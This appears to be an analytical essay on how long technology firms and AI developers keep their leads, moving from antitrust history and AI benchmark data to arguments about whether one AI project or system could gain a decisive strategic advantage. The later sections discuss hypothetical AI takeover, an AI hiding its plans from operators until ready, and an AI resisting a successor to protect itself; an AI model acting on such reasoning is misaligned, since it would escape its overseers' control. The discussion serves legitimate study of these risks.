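IBM used to include software in the price of its computers, so customers had little reason to pay another firm for it. The government sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969, and five months later IBM announced that it would charge for much of its software separately. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues that the lawsuit helped create the independent software industry. He also thinks it made IBM more cautious about controlling the personal computer. IBM was on trial in 1980 when it arranged to get the PC's operating system from Microsoft, which remained free to sell it to other computer makers.

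The counterclaim is that technology would have allowed software firms to grow even without government intervention. A few were selling programs before 1969. The System/360 had given them a large market because one program could run on many IBM machines, and rising software costs gave IBM its own reason to charge for software. Similarly, the small group that developed IBM's PC bought parts from other companies because it was in a hurry.

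If the lawsuit had been restraining IBM, the company should have become more aggressive after the government dropped the case in 1982. IBM did introduce a proprietary PC design in 1987, but by then its mainframe managers had regained control of the PC division, which would explain the change equally well. The lawsuit probably led IBM to price software separately some years earlier than it otherwise would have, but it is much less likely that the independent software industry depended on the lawsuit for its existence.

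### Microsoft and Google

The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 over its tactics against Netscape's browser. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. The following year an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned the break-up. Microsoft settled, agreeing to let PC makers promote rival software and to disclose information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows.

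Google was a young company at the time, and most people reached it through Microsoft's browser. Some argue that Microsoft could have steered those people to its own search engine or made Google work badly, but held back because the courts were watching. In 2019 Bill Gates blamed the case for distracting Microsoft while it was developing phone software, though he had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to a failure of management.

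Others reply that Microsoft had no search technology of its own until about 2005, when Google was already well ahead. Microsoft later made its own search engine the default in its browser, and most Windows users still chose Google. Blocking a popular website would also have given people a reason to change browsers.

The counterclaim seems stronger for Google's early success, since Microsoft had no good alternative to offer. But Microsoft could have bought a search company, and defaults affect what people use. The legal pressure may have mattered more for what it deterred Microsoft from trying, which leaves little evidence either way.

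### The search remedies and generative AI

After Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused both requests, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. In a passage quoted by MLex, he wrote that the government had "overreached" in asking for the sale of Chrome and possibly Android, because Google had not used them to impose any illegal restraints.

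Generative AI was central to the judge's reasoning in the Google search case, and he wrote that its emergence "changed the course of this case." He noted that no witness at the original trial had called AI products a near-term threat to search engines, but that the first witness at the remedies hearing put them at the centre of the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge's Google antitrust ruling singes but doesn't burn search giant*. He didn't think chatbots were close to replacing search. But Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that might, and that he preferred to let the market work. He also wrote that judges should be humble about designing remedies because they are not experts in economics or the industry, according to *Google Avoids Breakup but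 Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* (Rinehart, 2025).

In effect, the judge was relying partly on a platform shift to do what a break-up might have done. This is reasonable given how often such shifts have hurt dominant firms, but Google also develops some of the leading AI models, so it could still be in front after the shift. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine, which should make it harder for Google to repeat its strategy with AI assistants.

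Google can still pay for defaults and outbid rivals that earn less from each search. The judge worried that banning these payments would hurt the companies that receive them. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, replies that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the money. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The judge said in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion that he was prepared to reconsider a ban if the other measures failed to restore competition substantially.

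The final judgment, issued in December 2025, lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Google's share of search had hardly changed by mid-2026, but that was too early to judge the remedies. The two sides were still arguing in October about how to carry them out.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants to keep that ruling but reverse the decision to let Google pay to be the default. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Both sides asked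 for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the court had not heard the appeal as of 5 December.

### Google's advertising business

In April 2025 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google also held illegal monopolies in the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. Google runs AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for space, and DFP, software that websites use to manage the space they sell. Websites that wanted full access to AdX's advertisers had to use DFP, even if they preferred a rival's software.

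In a decision made public in September 2026, Brinkema refused to make Google sell either product. She ordered Google to connect both with Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and to let AdX send real-time bids to competing software, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The order also requires Google to share data and bans it from favouring its own products in bidding.

The 1956 decree gave AT&T's rivals technology but not customers. Brinkema's order is more likely to help rivals win customers, because websites could leave DFP and still receive bids from AdX's advertisers. But Google would still own both products and have a reason to make the connections work badly. By contrast, AT&T's local companies lost most of their reason to favour Western Electric once they had different owners. Google has appealed in this case too, and the Justice Department has not ruled out appealing the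 refusal to break up the business.

### Dominance under a working legal system

The table shows seven prominent US lawsuits in which the government sought to break up a technology leader.

| Target | Filed | Result | Years to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1949 | Free patent licences in 1956 | 7 |
| IBM | 1969 | Government dropped the case in 1982 | 13 |
| AT&T | 1974 | Break-up in 1984 | 10 |
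| Microsoft | 1998 | Rules on conduct in 2002 | 4 |
| Google (search) | 2020 | Rules on conduct in 2025 | 5 |
| Meta | 2020 | Government lost in 2025 | 5 |
| Google (advertising) | 2023 | Rules on conduct in 2026 | 3 |

Only one lawsuit led to a break-up, and three of the last four are still under appeal. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three recent attempts to break up major technology companies failed, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. A leading technology firm in the United States therefore has little reason to expect a court to break it up, though it may well have to change its contracts or give rivals more access.

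The cases also move slowly compared with technology. IBM's PC was already on sale when the government dropped its case, and ChatGPT came out after the government filed the search case but before the court ordered remedies. During a long case, the leader can keep profiting from its position, but a new technology may also weaken that position before the court acts.

Governments don't always want to weaken a dominant firm. AT&T avoided a break-up in 1956 largely because the military needed Bell Labs. When the government did insist, AT&T, which had about a million employees, gave up its local networks without a court having to use force. Its wealth and technical lead gave it influence over the law, but it still had to comply.

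The evidence on how long market leaders last comes from countries where governments could restrain them. Some leaders lost ground because a court acted, and others may have left rivals alone because they feared a lawsuit. We can't separate these effects from those of ordinary competition, so the rates at which leaders were displaced don't show how long a leader would last if no government could restrain it.

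## How long leads have lasted in the AI industry

The developer with the most capable AI model has changed every few weeks or months since early 2024. Turnover among leading firms is far slower in most industries, where half of the leaders typically keep their places for a decade or more. But the developer with the best model doesn't always have the most customers, so it helps to look at capability and market share separately.

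### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single number for each model. A single benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores close to 100%. Epoch therefore estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and fits an S-shaped curve to its scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (model's index − benchmark's difficulty)))

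Here, s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and s is 0.2, a model with an index of 130 should score 12%, and one with an index of 150 should score 88%. Models at 160 and 170 would both score above 98%, so only harder benchmarks could distinguish them.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make those models look better than they are.

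### Leading models and leading developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model was replacing another. The table groups the record-setting models by developer, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

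| Developer in the lead | Starting | Days in the lead | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | 1 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | 1 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | 2 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 | 2 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | 4 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 | 4 |
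| Anthropic | June 2026 | Still leading in these data | 1 |

The lead passed from one developer to another only nine times. OpenAI held it for 1,020 of the 1,183 days up to June 2026, or 86% of the time. Even after GPT-4 lost first place, OpenAI led about 80% of the time. As with consumer brands, the leading product can change while the leading company stays the same.

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus 126.5, and the uncertainty in each score is several points. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it raises the top score by any amount, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also revises old scores as new results come in. In its July data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but by September Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead.

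OpenAI later regained the lead on Epoch's index, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm with its own index, ranked Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra in September. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models held the top two places on Epoch's index by November. When two developers are this close, which one leads can depend on the benchmarks used.

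Rankings below first place also change quickly. Google ranked seventh among developers on Artificial Analysis's index in early September. By mid-November, its Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 60, three points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Faster progress is one reason leads have become shorter. Epoch found that the highest score rose by about 6 points a year for earlier models, but by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a follower is 4 points behind and improves at the same rate as the leader, it is eight months behind at the old rate but less than three and a half months behind at the new one.

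### How far behind open-weight models are

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and run the models. The best of these open-weight models show how quickly followers can match the leaders' earlier results.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the overall leader by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than the current best open-weight model. The average lag was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's. The stricter figure may be the better guide, because the average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI had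 found an average lag of three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025. Followers have stayed close, but there is little sign that they were catching up by early 2026.

The latest figures are similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tests.

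Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Still, open-weight models are now good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

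### Unreleased models

These comparisons include only models that outsiders have been able to test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch sees this as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale, though the figure doesn't show how many Mythos found.

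Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes and releases an equally good one in June. The leader is five months ahead, but the release dates are only one month apart. Open-weight developers have less reason to hold back a finished model, so their true lag is probably longer than release dates suggest. Among the leading closed developers, release dates could understate or overstate the lead, because the second-place company may be withholding a better model than the first-place company is.

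### ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share in 2026 vary widely. The research firm Sensor Tower put it at 46.4% of AI assistant users, while Graphite put it above 81% of sessions across six chatbots. Both can be right, because users and sessions are different measures. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical market in which ChatGPT's users open it five times as often as other assistants' users open theirs.

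| | Users | Sessions per user each month | Total sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 million | 20 | 920 million |
| All other assistants | 54 million | 4 | 216 million |
| ChatGPT's share | 46% | – | 81% |

Many people use more than one assistant. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and Google's Gemini once a month can count as one user of each, even though nearly all of that person's sessions are with ChatGPT. Market share also depends on which assistants are counted, because leaving out smaller ones raises the share of all the others.

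The user figure is better for judging how many people have tried an alternative, and so how easily they might switch, while the session figure better reflects which assistant people rely on now. Neither measures revenue, and both leave out most business use of AI models through companies' own software. Anthropic would look like a minor company in a study of chatbot use alone, but by August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues, much of it from coding and other work by AI agents.

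ChatGPT stayed the most popular assistant even though Anthropic and Google each held the capability record more than once. This fits the experiments on web search, in which many people kept whatever search engine they had. So a short lead in capability may not be enough to win consumers, and a company that loses that lead may keep its customers for years.

### Whether AI models are a natural monopoly

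An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that AI models have some of the features that create natural monopolies. Training a leading model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest developer can spread its training costs over the most sales. They describe competition among the leaders as fierce for now but expect these economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman make a similar argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about several layers of the industry, including chips and cloud computing, and propose rules like those for public utilities.

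Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree because they think following a leader quickly is cheap. Suppose a leading model costs $10 billion to train, and serving every customer costs another $10 billion. One developer could supply the market for $20 billion, but two that each trained their own model would together spend $30 billion. If the second could build a nearly equal model for $1 billion a few months later, the total would be $21 billion. A small share of the market might then be enough to keep the follower in business.

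Training costs seem to fall quickly for followers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about seven times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came within a point of GPT-5's score eight and a half months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries, but the gap is large enough that DeepSeek probably spent much less on computation.

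Followers can also copy a leader by training on its models' outputs, which researchers call distillation. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is often cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce good answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Leaders can ban suspicious accounts or hide their models' reasoning, but they can't stop distillation completely while they sell access to the public. Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps them overtake the leader, because the answers come from a model that already exists.

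Cheap copying makes it harder for the leader to recover its costs. A developer that spends $10 billion on a model and stays ahead for four months has to earn $2.5 billion a month from its lead. With a 12-month lead, it would need about $830 million a month. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that good, cheap open-weight models will turn AI models into a commodity and ruin the leaders' profit margins.

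The record so far supports part of each argument. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led Epoch's index between March 2023 and September 2026, as we would expect if high fixed costs limit how many companies can compete for first place. But none of the three has been able to hold first place against the others, and open-weight developers have stayed within months of them.

### Nvidia's lead in AI chips

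Nvidia has led the market for AI chips throughout these changes in which model is best. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion, about as much as Anthropic was on course to earn in revenue in a year.

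A chip is much harder to copy than an AI model. A rival has to design one, secure scarce manufacturing capacity at TSMC, and wait for the chips to be made. The rival also has to win over programmers, many of whom were using Nvidia's CUDA software long before ChatGPT. Moving their programs to another company's chips takes time and can introduce errors, so Nvidia benefits from switching costs and an indirect network effect that AI models mostly lack.

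Nvidia's largest customers are also a threat to it. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and can afford to rewrite their software to run on them. Intel also had a dominant chip and a large stock of compatible software before a new use for computers favoured a different design.

### What could make leads last longer

OpenAI's progress in 2026 is one reason to doubt that leads will stay short. In November it published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which includes a record of its pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If rivals can't work out how OpenAI did this, its lead could grow. But other developers may have made similar gains in private, and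 OpenAI's best public model still ranked behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index in November.

AI could also help its developers do research faster. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. AI may explain part of the increase, though coding is a narrow measure of research. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

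Faster research lengthens a lead only if the leader benefits more than its followers. Suppose a leader is 7 points ahead and both companies improve by 14 points a year, so the follower is six months behind. If better AI tools raise the leader's rate to 20 points while the follower stays at 14, the gap after a year will be 13 points, or about 11 months of the follower's progress. If the follower gets equally good tools a few months later, the gap will stop growing.

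A leader could keep those tools to itself. Competitors can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can use, but such a model also earns no revenue, so withholding it for long would be expensive. Releasing it only to a few trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, makes copying harder but gives up some of the revenue.

Computing power may limit followers more than know-how does. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights so that other companies could run it on their own hardware. More people could then use Kimi K3, but Moonshot would still need enough computing power of its own to train its next model.

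## Whether market dominance is a good analogy for AI dominance

Even the most dominant technology firms have paid taxes, obeyed court orders and bought electricity from other companies. People who worry about an early leader in AI fear it could gain an advantage so great that nobody could make it do any of these things. Several of the main arguments about whether this could happen borrow from the economics of firms.

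### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to Katja Grace's summary of his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), this depends on the gap in capability between the leading project and the next one. In the historical technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Whether that is enough depends on the length of the takeoff, Bostrom's term for AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project six months behind would go through nearly all of a 30-year takeoff alongside the leader, but if takeoff lasted a month, the leader would finish before the other project started.

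A follower could also begin its takeoff before the leader finishes and still end up far behind, because progress may speed up as AI improves itself. Suppose a system's capability first doubles in eight weeks, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Eight weeks into its takeoff, a project with a one-week lead has a system about 13% more capable than its follower's. After 15 weeks, still with a one-week lead, its system is twice as capable as the follower's, and half a week later it is three times as capable.

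Bostrom listed several things that could narrow the gap between the leading AI project and its rivals, including ideas spreading between projects and governments seizing the winner's gains. He also thought an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the world. An AI might accept a gamble that most people would refuse, such as one with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed.

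This argument depends on a burst of progress so short that rivals, customers and courts have no time to react, not on markets tending towards monopoly. Lasting technology monopolies such as ASML's took much longer to build.

### Hanson's case against a local explosion

The economist Robin Hanson thinks such a burst is very unlikely to happen inside one project. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes him as saying that a small team would have to find a powerful new AI design, keep it secret, and become better than the rest of the world combined at either innovation or theft. He gives 15 reasons to doubt this, arguing for example that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, that better algorithms had mostly followed better hardware, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

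In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances, in AI as elsewhere. If progress consists of 1,000 equally useful ideas, a project with ten that nobody else has is only about 1% ahead. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few big ideas matter most. If a single idea accounts for half of the value, whoever finds it could be far ahead.

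The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, since it learned Go without studying any human games and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied them. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how common large earthquakes are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed testing whether AI research is unusually lumpy by checking whether a few papers receive a larger share of citations in AI than in other fields. He expected to find no such difference, but later acknowledged that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same pattern.

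One of Hanson's readers pointed out that the atomic bomb is a harder case for him. Many separate improvements in physics and engineering produced no nuclear explosion until together they produced one equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT. Hanson accepts nuclear weapons as an exception to the usual pattern.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that a local explosion would need three rare things: a very lumpy advance, one that improves abilities broadly, and one that a single project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a one in ten chance and they were unrelated, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. A commenter objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would bring both. If those two always went together, the chance of all three would be one in 100.

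These arguments work best against a small, secretive team. The largest AI companies are still tiny compared with the world economy, but not compared with the rest of AI research.

### Christiano's nearly equal followers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects the leader to have strong rivals. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, he argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. The group will usually sell the technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Its work would then be worth $10 trillion a year, around an eighth of the world economy at the time. A developer that spends $100 billion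 a year would need only a 100-fold gain to produce the same value, so the required gain shrinks as AI budgets grow.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already bring almost the same economic growth and military power. The leader would therefore face rivals with nearly equal systems, in a world that AI had already transformed.

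In a debate about this essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse system always comes first, but not that it would have nearly the same effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, yet have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. He also argued that some abilities matter only once they are complete. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting.

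Christiano argues in his essay that the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly than the ability to build technology did between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for that ability, so it could jump when humans appeared, whereas AI developers are trying to make each system as useful as possible.

Yudkowsky also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. This example supports him less than it seems to, because economies of scale and network effects can give most of a market to a firm that is only slightly more capable than its rivals. An AI developer with few customers could still help stop the leader from taking over, just as a country with the second-best army can defend itself even if nobody buys its weapons.

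The leads measured so far fit Christiano's view, since open-weight developers have stayed within months of the best models. These leads can't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky expects the big change to come later, when AI systems can redesign themselves without much human help.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's assumption of gradual progress but argued that one project could win anyway. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Over the past 300 years, he argued, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In the faster future he imagined, a lead of between about four months and three years should give the same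 advantage as those 30 years.

In his model, projects discover ideas and decide whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use all public ideas plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Having more ideas also helps it discover new ones, so its advantage grows. This directly answers the objection that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

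Spies and leaks could give rivals the technology that a leading AI project keeps secret, but Kokotajlo thought spying and leaking wouldn't speed up as much as research would, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but it is much harder to stop leaks from a whole economy than from one AI project.

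Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future. In his main scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. However, if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead would pass his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

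### Ideas lead and clock-time lead

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. The two are related by a simple formula:

clock-time lead in years = leader's private ideas / ideas the follower gains each year

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead measured in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas may still grow slightly, but the follower needs far less time to catch up.

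The table below shows a leader whose hoard doubles while research in its field becomes ten times as fast. It assumes that the pace before the speedup is that of the Industrial Revolution, so that Kokotajlo's 30-year threshold applies.

| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower gains each year | 10 | 100 |
| Leader's private ideas | 10 | 20 |
| Clock-time lead | 1 year | About 10 weeks |
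| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | 30 years | 3 years |
| Private ideas needed for a decisive advantage | 300 | 300 |

To stay a year ahead, the leader would have needed 100 private ideas. Kokotajlo had assumed that a lead of the length typical today could survive much faster progress. He now thought that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

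One reply is that a shorter lead may be enough for a decisive advantage when everything moves faster. After the speed-up, the leader in the table has 7% of the private ideas it needs for a decisive advantage, up from 3%, although its clock-time lead has fallen by 80%. A commenter suggested that a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo thought there was probably a better model along those lines. On that view, his correction shows that a leader can't gain a decisive advantage just by keeping its hoard of ideas while the world speeds up, but not that faster progress makes such an advantage less likely.

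Kokotajlo's other reply is that one company might do a large share of the research. If a project produced 30 of the field's 100 new ideas each year and kept them all private, its stock of private ideas would grow from 20 to 110 in three years. The rest of the field would produce 70 a year, so the project would be about 19 months ahead. If it produced only one of the 100, it would be 12 weeks ahead. If the field sped up again, to 1,000 ideas a year, a 30% share would give the project 300 private ideas in one year, enough to pass the threshold in the table. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30% share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

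These calculations assume that nobody leaks the ideas or discovers them independently, and they ignore the revenue the leader loses by hoarding them. Still, they show that the result depends heavily on how much of the world's AI research happens inside one organisation.

### The time needed to attack and defend

A lead is decisive only if the leader can use it before its rivals protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, model this for AI systems that seek power for themselves. The first system ends up as the only powerful one if

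attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. Suppose the second system is 15 days behind and needs three days to set up a defence. It will be ready after 18 days, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare will fail. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes six, the first system wins before the second has even finished its takeoff.

In this model, the length of the takeoff makes no difference, because both systems take the same time to complete it. It matters much more in Bostrom's argument. The model and his argument are compatible if a fast takeoff also produces systems that can attack quickly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also point out that more developers mean a shorter lag, which makes a single winner less likely.

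The leading AI companies have often been only weeks apart. If rivals would take three weeks to catch up and another week to prepare a defence, the leader would have to have an attack ready in less than four weeks. The attack would also have to disable every rival permanently. A firm can lead its market without disabling its rivals, and it can spend years winning customers while they improve their own products.

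### Limits on the size of organisations

The history of firms also suggests that organisations stop growing long before they run everything. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson recalls that Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giants. Economists now mostly explain firm size by the choice to "make or buy". A company does a task itself when the task needs close coordination with its other work, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient. Hanson thinks people who expect one AI to do everything are making the same mistake as Marx and Engels.

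In 2019 the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that AI could remove many of the limits on the size of firms. Large companies have to monitor employees who have their own interests, and managers hide bad news from one another, as Nokia's did. If every worker were a copy of one AI that faithfully served the same person, most of these problems would disappear. The company could then achieve economies of scale that firms cannot reach today. Dai thought some countries might notice this and put all their productive resources under one AI.

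Firms also leave decisions to people who know local conditions. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all this knowledge, which is one reason markets work better than central planning. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig replied in 2025 that AI could collect and use much of it centrally. A chain's headquarters might learn what a good shop manager knows about her customers, and would then have less reason to let her decide what to stock. This resembles what Walmart's software already does, and it could make large firms larger.

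But AI could also make contracts between firms cheaper to write and enforce, which would help small firms. Starting out identical also doesn't guarantee that copies will coordinate perfectly. Two copies that work on different projects will have different information, and if they keep learning they may develop different goals too. Dai's argument also assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably serve one person, which they can't do yet. The argument does show why past limits on firm size are weak evidence about organisations staffed by AI, but not that one such organisation would beat all the others, because rivals could staff themselves with AI as well.

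### Which causes carry over to AI

The leader in AI could be a company, a government that has taken over the company's AI, or an AI system that has escaped human control, though people often write about these as if they were one thing. The table shows how the main causes that end or protect a firm's lead would apply to each.

| Cause | Company that owns the AI | State that takes it over | AI system acting for itself |
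|---|---|---|---|
| *Causes that end leads* | | | |
| Replacement effect | Applies, as new models displace sales of old ones | Weak, as it doesn't depend on sales | Weak, though a successor might have different goals |
| Internal conflict | Applies | Applies, between agencies and politicians | Weak if copies keep the same goals |
| Departing staff | Applies | Applies, though secrecy laws help | Copies can't resign, but others could steal them |
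| Customer choice | Applies | Weak, as it can raise taxes | Applies while it has to earn money |
| Antitrust | Applies | Doesn't apply at home | Applies only if someone can shut it down |
| *Causes that protect leads* | | | |
| Patents | Apply | Mostly irrelevant, as other states can ignore them | Unavailable without a legal owner |
| Contracts | Apply | Apply at home, less reliably abroad | Only if others choose to keep them |
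| Acquisitions | Apply | It can take over companies at home | Possible only through people or companies it controls |

Market dominance is a good analogy for ordinary commercial leads in AI, because a company that owns a leading AI is still a company. The analogy breaks down mainly when the AI system itself is dominant. An AI system has no shareholders or existing business to protect, but it might still hesitate to build a better successor, because a successor with different goals could get rid of it. This would resemble the replacement effect, in which a dominant firm has less reason to innovate because a new product would replace profits it already earns, except that the AI would be protecting itself rather than its profits.

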